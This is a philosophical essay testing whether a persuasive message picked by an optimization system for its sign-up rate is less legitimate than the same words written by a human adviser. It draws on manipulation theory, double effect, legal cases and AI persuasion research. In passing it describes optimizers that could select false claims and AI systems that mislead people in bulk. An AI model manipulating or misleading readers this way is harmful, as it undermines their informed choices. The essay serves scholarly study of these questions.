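# The identical-message objection to condemning persuasion by its origin

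## Two identical messages with different histories

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do without forcing them, and persuasion by wrongful means is usually called manipulation. On some accounts of manipulation, a message can be objectionable because of how it was produced, for example because a computer system picked it for its measured effect on readers. The identical-message objection to these accounts is that if someone without such a system had written the same words, it is hard to see how one text could be acceptable and the other not.

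One case will do for the whole argument. A tenant has no contents insurance, the kind of policy that pays for a tenant's own belongings. An adviser at a housing advice service thinks she ought to have some, and writes to her:

> Your landlord's insurance covers the building, not what you own inside it. If a fire or a burst pipe ruined your things, you would have to pay to replace them yourself unless you had contents insurance. Add up what it would cost to replace your furniture, clothes and laptop. If you could not easily pay that sum, buy a policy.

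The note has 60 words, everything in it is true of this tenant, and the adviser believes it. Call it the adviser's message.

In the second version, only the history differs. No adviser looks at the tenant's case. Instead, the service uses a system that produced 1,000 candidate notes, tested them on other tenants, and sent this tenant the one that brought in the most sign-ups. By coincidence, this "selected message" matches the adviser's note word for word. It reaches the same tenant at the same hour, from the same address, and is signed with the service's name. If it had carried the name of an adviser who never saw it, it would have misinformed the tenant about its source, and the two notes would no longer match. The note avoids "I recommend" for the same reason. Such a coincidence would be rare, but the example only needs it to be possible, since its purpose is to vary only the history.

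### How a message comes to be optimized

An optimized message is one that somebody chose or shaped because it scored well on a measure of its effect on readers. The simplest method is to generate many candidates, score them and keep the best.

In an example with invented numbers, the insurance system uses a language model, a program that generates text, to write 1,000 versions of the note. The service sends each version to 200 tenants, 200,000 people in all, and counts how many buy a policy. A typical version gets 4 buyers (2 percent), and the best gets 13 (6.5 percent). The system keeps only that one.

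Some of the lead may be luck. Even if all 1,000 versions had the same true rate of 2 percent, the top one would still get at least 12 buyers about half the time, because so many versions are competing and each has so few readers. A careful operator would send each of the leading 20 to another 5,000 tenants and choose again. Suppose the note above wins that round too, with 200 buyers, or 4 percent. That is a better estimate of its true rate than the higher figure from the first round.

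This procedure doesn't check whether a note is true, or whether the tenants who bought a policy needed one. A version claiming that the law requires tenants to insure their belongings would have gone through the same count and might have won. In the example, the winning note happened to be true and sensible.

Because tenants would react to the same words in the same way, the adviser's message also has a 4 percent sign-up rate, even though nobody measured it. The difference is that the tenant received the selected message because of its rate, whereas she would have received the adviser's message whatever its rate was.

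Testing every candidate on real people is slow, so some systems predict the effect instead. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with political conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to act as a reward model, which scores text, in this case by estimating how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn of a participant's chat, a second model drafted 12 possible replies (20 in a later study), and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

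Other systems train the writer itself on the score. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a model that Meta built to suggest wordings for advertisements. Advertisers on Facebook had already been testing several texts for one ad while leaving the picture, title and audience alone, so Meta had a store of pairs in which only the words differed. It knew which text in each pair had the higher click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it. A reward model learned from these pairs to score new text. Then reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, pushed the ad writer towards text that the reward model rated highly. In outline the training maximized

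score − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length of the text)

where the weights β and α set how heavily drift and length count against a text. After training of this kind there need be no contest between candidates when the model writes a particular ad. The selection has already happened, in the shaping of the model.

Real messages often have mixed histories. An advertiser using the Facebook tool enters a text, looks at the model's variations, perhaps edits some, and picks up to five versions. Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best. A person approved the words, but a measure of their effect influenced which words were used, both before and after the approval. Training can also happen without human readers. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small language model learns to persuade by practising on another model that plays the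 reader.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) measures success in training by the gap in click-through rate between the machine's text and a human-written ad for the same item. A machine text that matched the human one word for word would have an expected gap of zero, because the measure depends on the words and not on their origin.

### Three questions about one message

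Three questions are easily confused here: whether the message is true, whether it is legitimate (a morally acceptable way to influence its reader), and whether the sender deserves blame. The sender is the person or organization responsible for the message reaching the reader, even if someone else wrote it.

Whether a message is true does not settle whether it is a legitimate way to persuade someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear that 90 percent survive than when they hear that 10 percent die. Both statements are true and report the same fact, yet philosophers still disagree about whether a surgeon who picks the first for its effect is manipulating the patient. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms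 from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that exploiting someone's emotions to get them to act need not give them any false belief. Conversely, few people would call it manipulation if an adviser honestly misread a policy and passed the mistake on to a tenant, even though the tenant was told something false.

Legitimacy and blame are harder to separate. A clerk who forwards a bullying letter without opening it has sent something illegitimate but may deserve little blame. It is less clear whether anyone can manipulate without meaning to. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jongepier and Klenk report that the philosopher Marcia Baron finds something strange in the apology "I didn't realize I was manipulating you", while Kate Manne allows that manipulation can be unwitting.

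The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a packed subway train whose passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes, to make him late for his own interview. The entry uses the example to argue that unavoidable accidental influence does not license deliberate influence, which seems right. An accidental bump could have been just as forceful and made the rival just as late, yet only Jones did wrong. One explanation is that a deliberate push is a worse way to treat somebody. Another is that the two pushes are equally bad for the rival, but only Jones deserves blame. A defender of the identical-message objection will prefer the second explanation and apply it to the two insurance notes.

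### Views of manipulation

Legitimacy would be easier to judge if there were an agreed account of manipulation. There is none, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the line between harmful manipulation and legitimate influence as contentious among researchers. Most philosophical accounts belong to one of three families:

- Bypassing accounts hold that manipulation gets around the target's reasoning.
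- Trickery accounts hold that it leads the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or undeserved guilt.
- Pressure accounts hold that it makes refusal costly, without going as far as coercion.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative because each account fits some familiar cases and misses others. Nagging doesn't bypass anybody's reasoning, and if "bypassing" is stretched to cover every appeal to feeling, it includes graphic warnings about smoking, which hardly seem manipulative. The trickery account misses a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the teenager tricks nobody. The pressure account misses Iago, who ruins Othello by misleading him. Some philosophers combine the accounts, so that influence is manipulative if it fits any one of them. Others look to the influencer's frame of mind. On Michael Klenk's indifference view, influence is manipulative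 when its means were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the target. A few doubt that any definition will work.

The wording of the insurance note provides little basis for calling it manipulative under any of the three families of accounts. The note gives the tenant a sum to do and contains no false statements or threats. If the selected message is manipulative anyway, the reason must be its history.

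On a process-based view, whether influence is manipulative depends at least partly on how and why somebody produced it, so one of two identical messages can be manipulative while the other is not. Claudia Mills, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good while knowing that they are bad. Someone who doesn't know the reasons are bad is arguing badly in good faith, possibly in the same sentences. Jongepier and Klenk take from Moti Gorin a case that is closer to the selected message. A politician finds that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she does not care about the environment herself. They judge that this seems to be manipulation even though her arguments are good. A process-based theorist can give history a little weight or a lot,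 and need not condemn every optimized message.

A content-based view holds that legitimacy depends only on what a message says and does to its reader in a given setting. The setting includes the reader's circumstances, the timing and the apparent source, so a content-based theorist can condemn a frightening letter to an anxious widow and accept the same letter to her solicitor. The view rules out a different verdict when the message, its effect and the setting all stay the same. Some trickery theorists lean this way, since they ask whether the state of mind that the influence produces is actually faulty, whereas Mills asks whether the influencer thinks it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Jason Hanna in this group, but he also requires that the influence be intentional, so his position supports the content-based view at most in part.

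Definitions written for AI systems may leave out intention, because it is hard to establish whether a model has any. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, call a system's communication manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the communication bypassed their deliberation, gave them a faulty state of mind or put them under pressure. Benefit can be defined by the objective that the designers gave the system. The selected message meets the benefit condition, since the insurance system's objective was to get sign-ups. It fails the other condition if the tenant does the sum and buys a policy because of the result. Under this definition, a message's history is therefore relevant but not enough to make the message manipulative.

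### Process harm and outcome harm

Research on AI persuasion has its own distinction between process and outcome harm. For El-Sayed and colleagues, outcome harm comes from the result of persuasion, as when an AI system uses sound arguments to talk someone into a healthier diet and the person then develops an eating disorder. Process harm comes from the manipulative elements of persuasion, which bypass or work against a person's reasoning or exploit a bias. On this account, rational persuasion can lead to outcome harm but involves no process harm.

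They focused on process for practical reasons. Outcomes vary between users. Counting calories, for example, helps one person but endangers another who is already underweight. Companies' rules also mostly dealt with outcomes already, and people do not review the vast quantity of text that these systems send to users. It is therefore urgent to know what counts as a bad process, and whether optimizing a message for its effect is one.

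But "process" in "process harm" means what goes on in the reader's reasoning, while in "process-based view" it means how and why somebody came to produce the message. A person can therefore worry a great deal about process harm and still hold a content-based view. With the two insurance notes, the same tenant reads the same words in the same setting, so her reasoning and its consequences are the same in both cases. Process harm and outcome harm are therefore the same for both notes, and assessing them doesn't involve the 1,000 candidates.

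Later work keeps this meaning. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) locates process harm in the use of cognitive shortcuts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured process and outcome harm separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. As a proxy for process harm, they counted how often a model used manipulative cues. For outcome harm, they measured changes in belief and behaviour, compared with people who read static information cards. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict the model's success, which is some reason not to assume that a message picked for its effect must be full of them. Akbulut and colleagues also observe that the European Union's AI Act defines harmful manipulation mainly by outcome, since its ban applies only where a technique causes significant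 harm or is likely to.

They define manipulation as *deliberately* subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, but their count of manipulative cues can't show whether the influencer acted deliberately. The experiments do vary the history in one respect, since some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative cues and others to a model with only a hidden goal. But that difference affects the measure of process harm only through the cues that appear in the text. The count would therefore be the same for the adviser's message and the selected message, presumably zero.

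## The objection: the same words should get the same verdict

The tenant could not tell which of the two insurance notes she had received, and either note would affect her in the same way. An objector can argue from this that both deserve the same moral verdict. No published work seems to set the argument out under the name "identical-message objection", so these premises are a reconstruction:

1. The adviser's message and the selected message give the tenant the same reasons and have the same effect on her, in the same setting.
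2. The legitimacy of a message depends only on the reasons it gives its reader and the effect it has on her in that setting.
3. The adviser's message is legitimate.
4. So the selected message is legitimate too.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the notes have the same moral status, and premise 3 states what that status is. Premise 1 is hard to deny, because the example is built to make it true. The note gives the tenant the same facts whoever typed it, and it doesn't cite an adviser's opinion. This is a reply to the objection that she has more reason to act on the note when a real adviser endorses it.

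Someone who felt sure that the selected message was illegitimate could accept premises 1 and 2, reject premise 3, and conclude that the adviser did wrong as well. That would be sensible if the text were different. For example, a note warning the tenant that she would be homeless by Christmas would be objectionable whether it came from an adviser or a system. But this message is 60 words long, calm, true and useful, and it is hard to condemn a housing adviser for writing it.

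That leaves premise 2, which states the content-based view. Process-based theorists reject it, and several accounts of manipulation support them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marcia Baron's view that someone can manipulate by aiming to get her way while being reckless about how she does it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan never consciously intends that. Someone else might send the same gifts out of generosity. If Manne is right about Joan, the gifts alone do not determine whether the giver is manipulating anyone, so an objector must argue for premise 2 rather than merely repeat that the words are the same.

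### Intention and permissibility

The best support for the objection comes from a debate about killing. According to the Doctrine of Double Effect, it can be permissible to cause deaths as an unavoidable and proportionate side effect of pursuing a good end, but not to intend those deaths as an end or as a means. McMahan (2009) writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that most moral philosophers once accepted that intention matters in this way, but that the doctrine has probably become a minority position.

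The standard example has the same structure as the two insurance notes. Two pilots in a just war each bomb a military facility beside a children's hospital, destroying both. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility and foresees that the children will die. The terror bomber wants the children dead to frighten the enemy into surrender, and bombs the facility because the explosion will be big enough to kill them. Both pilots perform the same actions, and the same people die.

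The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom McMahan quotes, imagines a pilot asking beforehand whether he may drop the bombs. If intention settled the matter, the answer would depend on what he intended. Thomson finds this absurd. To find out whether he may drop them, the pilot needs to know about the world, such as how many people would die and what the raid would achieve, rather than "looking inward".

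Suppose a manager at the housing service asks a colleague whether they may send the tenant the note. The colleague would want to know whether the facts in it are right and whether the tenant already has a policy. It would be strange to answer that it depends on whether the manager picked the note for its sign-up rate.

Thomson thinks that people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether it shows the person who does it to be bad. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon discusses her example of a doctor whose dying patient is in great pain and wants the only drug that will relieve it, which will also kill him. The doctor dislikes the patient and gives him the drug with relish. That is a serious moral fault in the doctor, but it does not follow that the patient should have to wait for a kinder one to come on duty. An objector would add that the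 tenant should not have to wait for someone sincere to write sound advice.

Scanlon doubts that this confusion fully explains the appeal of intention, and offers his own explanation. In one of his cases, a hospital has enough of a drug to save either five patients or one patient whose illness is further advanced, and it may treat the five. In another, the five need organs, and only the single patient needs the drug. If the staff withhold it, he will die in time for his organs to save the others. Everyone Scanlon asked thought this wrong. He explains the difference by the duty to treat a patient, which has an exception when others need the same drug but not when they need the patient's organs. Withholding the drug is therefore wrong whatever the staff have in mind, although it is tempting to say that it is wrong because they would intend his death.

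The same pattern applies to persuasion. People have a duty not to mislead tenants into buying things, and a high sign-up rate doesn't justify breaking it. If the insurance system had picked the version claiming that the law requires tenants to insure their belongings, sending it would have been wrong however many tenants signed up, because the claim was false. The note it did pick misleads nobody about insurance, so sending it needs no excuse, and it doesn't matter that the sign-up rate would have been a poor one.

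### How far the support goes

McMahan is not persuaded by Thomson's pilot example. He replies that defenders of the older view never told people to decide what is permissible by inspecting their own minds. The terror bomber already has his reason for bombing and may want to know whether he can permissibly act for that reason. Defenders of the older view can tell him that he can't. McMahan also cites Warren Quinn, who held that people have a stronger right against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm. Frances Kamm denies this. She thinks the terror bomber's victims have no right that he refrain merely to keep his bad intention from leading to the bombing.

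McMahan answers Kamm with a case in which an enemy is about to murder an innocent man. A bystander could save the man only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of the bystander's own bones, so the bystander is not obliged to save him. Instead, the bystander shoots the man to keep his organs usable for other patients. The man would have died at the same time anyway, yet killing him seems wrong, whereas letting him die would not have been. Kamm and Thomson both think killing is often worse than letting die, so they too seem to give weight to a fact about the agent that makes no difference to how the victim fares.

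This is a good reply to anyone who holds that facts about the agent can never count. It helps the critic of the selected message less. Quinn's right is a right against harm, and a tenant who uses the insurer's money to replace her furniture after a fire has not suffered any. A view of Sophie Gibert's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the same problem for the critic. Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some independent right. If she is correct, the critic must name a right of the tenant's that the selected message infringes and the adviser's message does not.

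McMahan points out that philosophers who deny the relevance of intention do not claim that it never matters. It can matter, for example, when someone has promised to act only with a certain intention. Scanlon describes a man who pours out his troubles to a friend who seems sympathetic but finds him ludicrous and is planning to put him in a comic novel. Even if the friend never writes it, the man has a complaint, because he would not have confided in him had he known. In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Lillehammer (2010) explains how Scanlon developed this thought in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). An intention can make an act impermissible when people present themselves as moved by reasons that do not move them, or when others deal with them only because of a mistaken belief about their reasons. Scanlon calls the role of intention in such cases derivative, because the underlying wrong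 is to mislead people about one's intentions or to take advantage of their mistake.

Advice often depends on such beliefs. Suppose the tenant trusts letters from the housing service because she assumes that the staff choose their words to inform her. Her assumption is true if she received the adviser's message and false if she received the selected message, although she reads the same words and reacts the same way. If the service is relying on her mistake, premise 2 is false as it stands, because the two messages differ in legitimacy despite having the same reasons and effects. But the problem would then be her mistake rather than the measuring. If the service told its tenants plainly that it tests its letters and keeps the ones that sell the most policies, it could keep testing without exploiting anyone's mistake.

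Scanlon also lets origin matter in another way. He defines an act's "meaning" as the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to act for a particular reason. Lillehammer retells Scanlon's example of a Mafioso who pays for a restaurant meal to show off, with no thought for what he owes his host. Paying is permissible, since he is only required to hand over the money, but it shows his host no respect. For Scanlon, blaming someone means judging that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and changing one's own attitude to them accordingly. An objector can therefore say that the tenant may trust the housing service less once she learns how it picks its letters, even though sending this one was permissible.

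Lillehammer doubts that an act's meaning can always be separated so neatly from its permissibility. Suppose someone tells your friends, in front of you, that you entered a talent competition and the judges threw you out in the first round. This is true and would have come out eventually, but he says it only to humiliate you. Scanlon might trace the wrong to the speaker's likely future bullying, or to a general ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Lillehammer replies that the reason for the remark helps make it the kind of act it is, and that anyone who recognizes a deliberate humiliation needs no deeper explanation of why it is wrong.

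His example counts against premise 2, since a tactless friend could tell the same story to amuse everyone and embarrass you without meaning to humiliate you. But this doesn't show that choosing a message for its sign-up rate is like choosing it out of cruelty. Someone who wants to humiliate you wants something bad for you, whereas a service that wants more sign-ups may also want its tenants to be properly insured.

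### Laws and the motives behind them

Courts face a version of this problem when legislators pass an acceptable text for a bad reason. In 1965 the US Congress made it a crime to knowingly destroy or mutilate a draft registration certificate. A protester named O'Brien burned his in front of a crowd, hoping to win people over to his antiwar beliefs, and argued after his arrest that Congress had passed the amendment to restrict free speech. He had some evidence for this, since the legislative history made it clear that the amendment was aimed at antiwar protest, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *O'Brien, United States v. 391 U.S. 367 (1968)*. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the US Supreme Court still upheld his conviction, holding that the purpose of Congress was no ground for striking down an "otherwise constitutional statute". O'Brien's own state of mind still mattered,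 because the crime required him to act knowingly.

In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how Jackson, Mississippi, responded when it had to desegregate its public recreational facilities. The city council opened its parks to everyone but closed four swimming pools and gave up its lease on a fifth, saying that it could not run integrated pools safely and economically. The YMCA kept the fifth pool open for whites. The justices let the closures stand by five votes to four. *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)* (Eisenberg, 1986) quotes the justices as saying that a legislative act is not unconstitutional "solely because of the motivations of the men who voted for it".

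A practical argument supports this position. If a court strikes down a law only because of the legislators' reasons for passing it, they can pass the same text again and give better reasons, and everybody will live under the same law as before. Similarly, the housing service could withdraw the selected message, ask an adviser to read and approve it, and send the same 60 words the next morning. An objector will ask what the tenant gained from the delay.

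The cases support the objection only modestly. Eisenberg notes that two later decisions, in 1976 and 1977, undermined what *Palmer* said about motive. Judges also have reasons unrelated to morality to be cautious about motive. Legislators may vote the same way for different reasons, and a court may hesitate to overrule elected lawmakers on a guess about what they were thinking. In Jackson, the motive is also hard to separate from the effect, because closing pools to avoid sharing them sends a message to the city's Black residents.

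### A test that leaves out the sender

Content-based theorists still have to say which messages are acceptable. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, offers a test they can use. He calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under them. In semi-ideal conditions, she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think it over. Tarsney does not assume that she then reasons well. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly create for real people, so that nobody has to make controversial judgments about what a perfectly rational person would believe.

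Suppose the tenant puts her chance of a burglary this year at 2 percent, and would put it at 3 percent if she had all the information. A letter that lowered her estimate to 1 percent would be deceptive, because it would leave her two points away from 3 percent instead of one. A letter that raised it to 10 percent would also be deceptive, because it would leave her seven points away, even though it moved her in the right direction.

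Suppose she would choose to go without insurance if nobody wrote to her. The note is manipulative if it tends to make her buy a policy that she would, on informed reflection, regard as worse for her than having none. That depends on the value of her belongings, the price of a policy and what it covers, not on who wrote the note or how many rival versions it beat. If policies near her were expensive and paid out very little, both notes could be manipulative even though every sentence in them was true, but neither is manipulative if a policy would serve her well.

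Like Kenton and colleagues, Tarsney leaves out intention partly because it is hard to establish in a model. The people behind the model may not have the intention either. A political campaign might use a language model to write individual texts to voters, and some of the texts might be false without anyone on the staff knowing or intending it. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian is also dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

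The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty with an algorithm that, like the insurance system, keeps whatever content increases some behaviour. The algorithm might well settle on influences that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen them deliberately. If manipulation requires intent, and the algorithm has none, then these influences are not manipulation. According to the entry, many people are likely to dislike both that answer and the opposite one, that manipulation requires no state of mind. Premise 2 at least gives a consistent result, since it makes a message equally fair or unfair whether it comes from an algorithm, a calculating salesman or an adviser.

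Tarsney's definitions are consistent with the objection, but one of his proposals seems to conflict with it. He thinks AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people normally apply to one another. He gives the example of a carmaker that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. He says people tolerate this from human advertisers because they expect it and can allow for it. Under his stricter standard, the same advertisement could be unacceptable because a language model wrote it.

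Tarsney gives three main reasons for the stricter standard. AI systems can produce misleading material in enormous quantities, they may become unusually good at misleading people without saying anything false, and people may come to trust them blindly. He says he trusts his navigation app so much that it could easily steer him past particular billboards. None of these reasons makes one copy of the car advertisement worse than the other. The number of other misleading messages doesn't change this one. Unusual skill at misleading would show in the wording and its effect, which are the same in both copies. The reader's trust is also the same if both copies seem to come from the same source. Together, the three reasons support a rule for a whole class of messages, just as a speed limit applies even to drivers who could safely go faster. An objector can accept such a rule and still hold that the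 two advertisements mislead their readers equally. The insurance note passes even the stricter test if it leads the tenant towards a choice she would endorse.

Tarsney would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output. This is consistent with Tarsney's definitions, which ignore origin, because the record is meant to help readers, and software that checks messages for them, find out which models often mislead and whether somebody asked for a misleading text. Origin can be evidence about a message without determining whether the message is acceptable.

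A more serious weakness is that Tarsney judges influence by its outcome and not its method. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She would endorse staying away, so by Tarsney's definition Irving has not manipulated her. According to the entry, he plausibly did something at least slightly wrong, because it would have been better to help her honestly. An objector can repair the test without bringing in origin. If Irving played on Tonya's guilt, that is a fact about how his words affected her, and the same words from a system would have played on her guilt too.

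### The same sentence as a lie and as a mistake

Lying is a harder problem for premise 2 because it is so familiar. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein gives the example of a marketer who says that a product will cure baldness, knowing that it won't. A marketer whom the manufacturer had fooled could say the same thing without lying. Sunstein also remembers a man from a mental hospital near his father's building sites who used to hand his father a large cheque and assure him that he had the funds to cover it. He didn't, but Sunstein does not think that the man was exactly lying, or that anyone would be as angry with him as with a liar. A swindler who said the same words and handed over the same cheque would have been committing fraud.

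Both marketers' customers hear the same claim, believe it and waste the same amount of money. Yet most people would say the liar wronged his customer in a way that the fooled marketer did not. If so, messages with the same words and the same effect can differ in legitimacy, and premise 2 is false as a general rule.

An objector can try Thomson's answer, that the liar is a worse person but that neither marketer should have used the sentence. This answer has some merit, since a consumer protection office would want both advertisements withdrawn regardless of what either marketer believed. But a customer who learns that the marketer knew the truth has a new complaint, about how he treated her as well as about his character. The objector would do better to admit that lying is an exception and ask whether the selected message resembles a lie.

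Whether a true message can be a lie depends on how lying is defined. Sunstein quotes Thomas Carson's definition of a lie, "a deliberate false statement that the speaker warrants to be true". By that definition, nobody could lie to the tenant by sending the insurance note, because everything in it is true. Sunstein also quotes Arnold Isenberg, for whom a person lies by making a statement they don't believe in order to get someone else to believe it. The speaker need not think the statement is false, so even a true statement can be a lie. If nobody at the housing service had any opinion on whether the note was true, the service would come close to lying when it sent the selected message.

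Even then, the sign-up count would not be the problem. An assistant who copied the note from an old leaflet without taking in what it said would be in the same position as the service, though nobody had measured anything. Conversely, a service that tested 1,000 versions and then had an adviser check the one with the most sign-ups would believe what it sent. What a sender knows or believes may well matter morally, as it does in some laws, but it can vary independently of whether anyone optimized the message.

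### The text, the act and the sender

"Message" can mean the words or the act of sending them, and people easily move from judging either one to judging the sender. The strength of the objection depends on which of the three someone is judging.

The text is the sequence of 60 words. Applied to the text, the objection is that two copies of the same words must be equally accurate if they describe the same tenant at the same time. This is true, and any process-based theorist can accept it. Some of the objection's appeal may come from this truism, since "but it's the same message!" sounds unanswerable when it is only about the words.

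The act is sending those words to this tenant at this hour. Applied to the act, the objection is that the adviser and the service would do the same thing to the tenant, so if one act is permissible, the other is too. Premise 2 is about the act, because a message is legitimate to the extent that it is an acceptable way of influencing someone, and influencing someone is an act. Lying to people and humiliating them are also acts, and they are evidence against the premise because the agent's state of mind seems to help determine what the agent has done to the other person.

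Earlier, the service also tested unchecked versions of the note on other tenants. If one version claimed that the law requires contents insurance, the people who received it have a complaint. They would have that complaint even if the service had discarded the results and never written to the tenant in the example. Condemning the test is therefore different from condemning the message that did best in it.

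The service also cannot excuse its method the way Scanlon excuses motives. Lillehammer reports Scanlon's argument that permissibility applies only to things people can choose between, and that people cannot simply choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer thinks the argument fails, but even if it succeeds, it does not excuse the service's method, because an organization can choose between picking its letters by counting sign-ups and having advisers write them. The method can therefore be right or wrong. An objector can agree with this and still ask what was wrong with sending the letter that the method happened to produce.

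The objection is weakest when applied to judgments of the sender. It would imply that if a note is fine, nobody can fairly criticize the person or organization that sent it. Thomson's doctor and Scanlon's Mafioso are counterexamples, since each acts permissibly but is still open to criticism. An adviser who has thought about the tenant's circumstances deserves credit that the service does not. Objectors can safely concede this if they do not also have to concede that the service wronged the tenant by sending her the note.

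### A strong version and a modest one

The strong version of the objection is that origin never matters to legitimacy, and therefore that condemning any message by its origin is a fallacy. This is premise 2 without exceptions, so a single pair of messages with the same words and effect but different legitimacy would refute it. Lying, deliberate humiliation and exploiting a friend's confidence all seem to supply such pairs. A defender could treat some of these differences as matters of blame rather than legitimacy, or say that the setting differs because the reader's beliefs about the sender are true in one case and false in the other. But whether those beliefs are true depends partly on how the message came about. If the setting includes such facts, the strong version no longer excludes origin.

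The modest version is that optimization alone is not enough to condemn a message. It needs a much weaker premise than premise 2, namely that choosing a message for its measured effect does not make it illegitimate if it gives its reader true and relevant reasons and its sender does not exploit any mistake the reader is making. Origin can still matter. A lie is worse than an honest mistake, and a service may do wrong by hiding its methods or failing to check what it sends. Most optimized messages could even be illegitimate, provided something besides optimization made them so. One legitimate optimized message would prove the modest version, and the proposed example is the selected message, sent by a service that is open about its methods.

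Some philosophers would reject even this. On Klenk's indifference view, the selected message is manipulative because the system chose its wording to get sign-ups, not to reveal reasons to the tenant. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates what counts as manipulation from when and why manipulation is wrong. Shlomo Cohen counts many harmless ways of smoothing social interactions as manipulation and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Someone could therefore accept Klenk's definition and still think the message acceptable to send. To defeat the modest version, a critic has to explain why choosing true and useful words for their effect wrongs the reader.

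## Whether judging a message by its origin is a genetic fallacy

An objector may also accuse the critic of the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting something because of its origin when the origin is irrelevant to the question. The critic would be committing it by condemning the selected message because a system picked it for its sign-ups. If the charge is right, the critic's argument fails, and we can reject it without working out what makes influence legitimate.

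According to Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in an online guide to logical errors, judging an idea by its past is fallacious "unless its history is in some way relevant to its present value". An objector who accuses a critic of this fallacy must therefore show that the message's origin has no bearing on what the critic concluded from it, not just that the critic mentioned the origin.

### How the term has changed

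Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says the term "genetic fallacy" probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. It first meant confusing the history of a scientific theory with its logical structure, which some philosophers describe as mixing up the context of discovery with the context of justification. As an early use, Klement cites *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934) by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who often get the credit for coining the term. But in 1926 Mortimer Adler had already accused Will Durant's *The Story of Philosophy* of "the fallacy of genetic interpretation".

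The chemist August Kekulé claimed to have discovered the ring structure of benzene in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against that structure, as Fallacy Files points out, and chemists had to test the idea like any other.

The term later spread beyond science. Some writers used it for any confusion of a thing's origin with its nature, but most now use it for judgments about beliefs and theories of every kind. Logic textbooks still differ on whether the fallacy is a kind of *ad hominem* argument, which attacks the person who holds a view, and on whether it includes praising an idea for its origin as well as condemning it. Klement finds an inconsistency in a textbook by Morris Engel, who defines the fallacy as trying to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source, but explains the error by saying that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability.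 If that explanation is right, praising an idea for its origin is also a fallacy, and "An adviser wrote this, so it must be true" is as poor an argument as "A system picked this, so it must be false".

Klement gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be a fallacy to infer that her position is wrong. It would also be a fallacy to infer that she was right if the position had instead cost her campaign contributions, though people might admire her courage. She resembles Moti Gorin's insincere environmentalist, who seemed to Jongepier and Klenk to be manipulating voters. Klement's point is compatible with their view, because a politician can be right about the environment and still have manipulated the people she convinced.

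### What an origin can show about truth

The genetic fallacy has a simple explanation in most cases. Whether the cat is on the mat depends on where the cat is, and it makes no difference whether a priest or a convict believes it, or whether the belief came from looking or from a blow to the head. But looking is a much better guide to cats than a blow to the head. The way a belief arose can therefore be evidence about whether it is true, and Klement sets out several arguments that use such evidence properly. One of them runs roughly as follows:

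1. A person believes a claim.
2. The belief came from a particular process.
3. That process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones.
4. So the claim is true.

The premises strongly support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. The argument works for the adviser's message if the adviser looks up each landlord's policy and is nearly always right about what it covers. The sign-up count gives the selected message no such support, because it doesn't measure whether the message is true.

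That does not yet make the selected message unreliable. Klement mentions that philosophers struggle to say how widely or narrowly to describe the process behind a belief, and the same difficulty arises here. A language model wrote the 1,000 candidate notes before the count was made, so someone who looks only at the count leaves out the stage at which any knowledge of insurance would have entered. If the model rarely makes mistakes about insurance, most of the notes would be accurate, and the winner might well be too.

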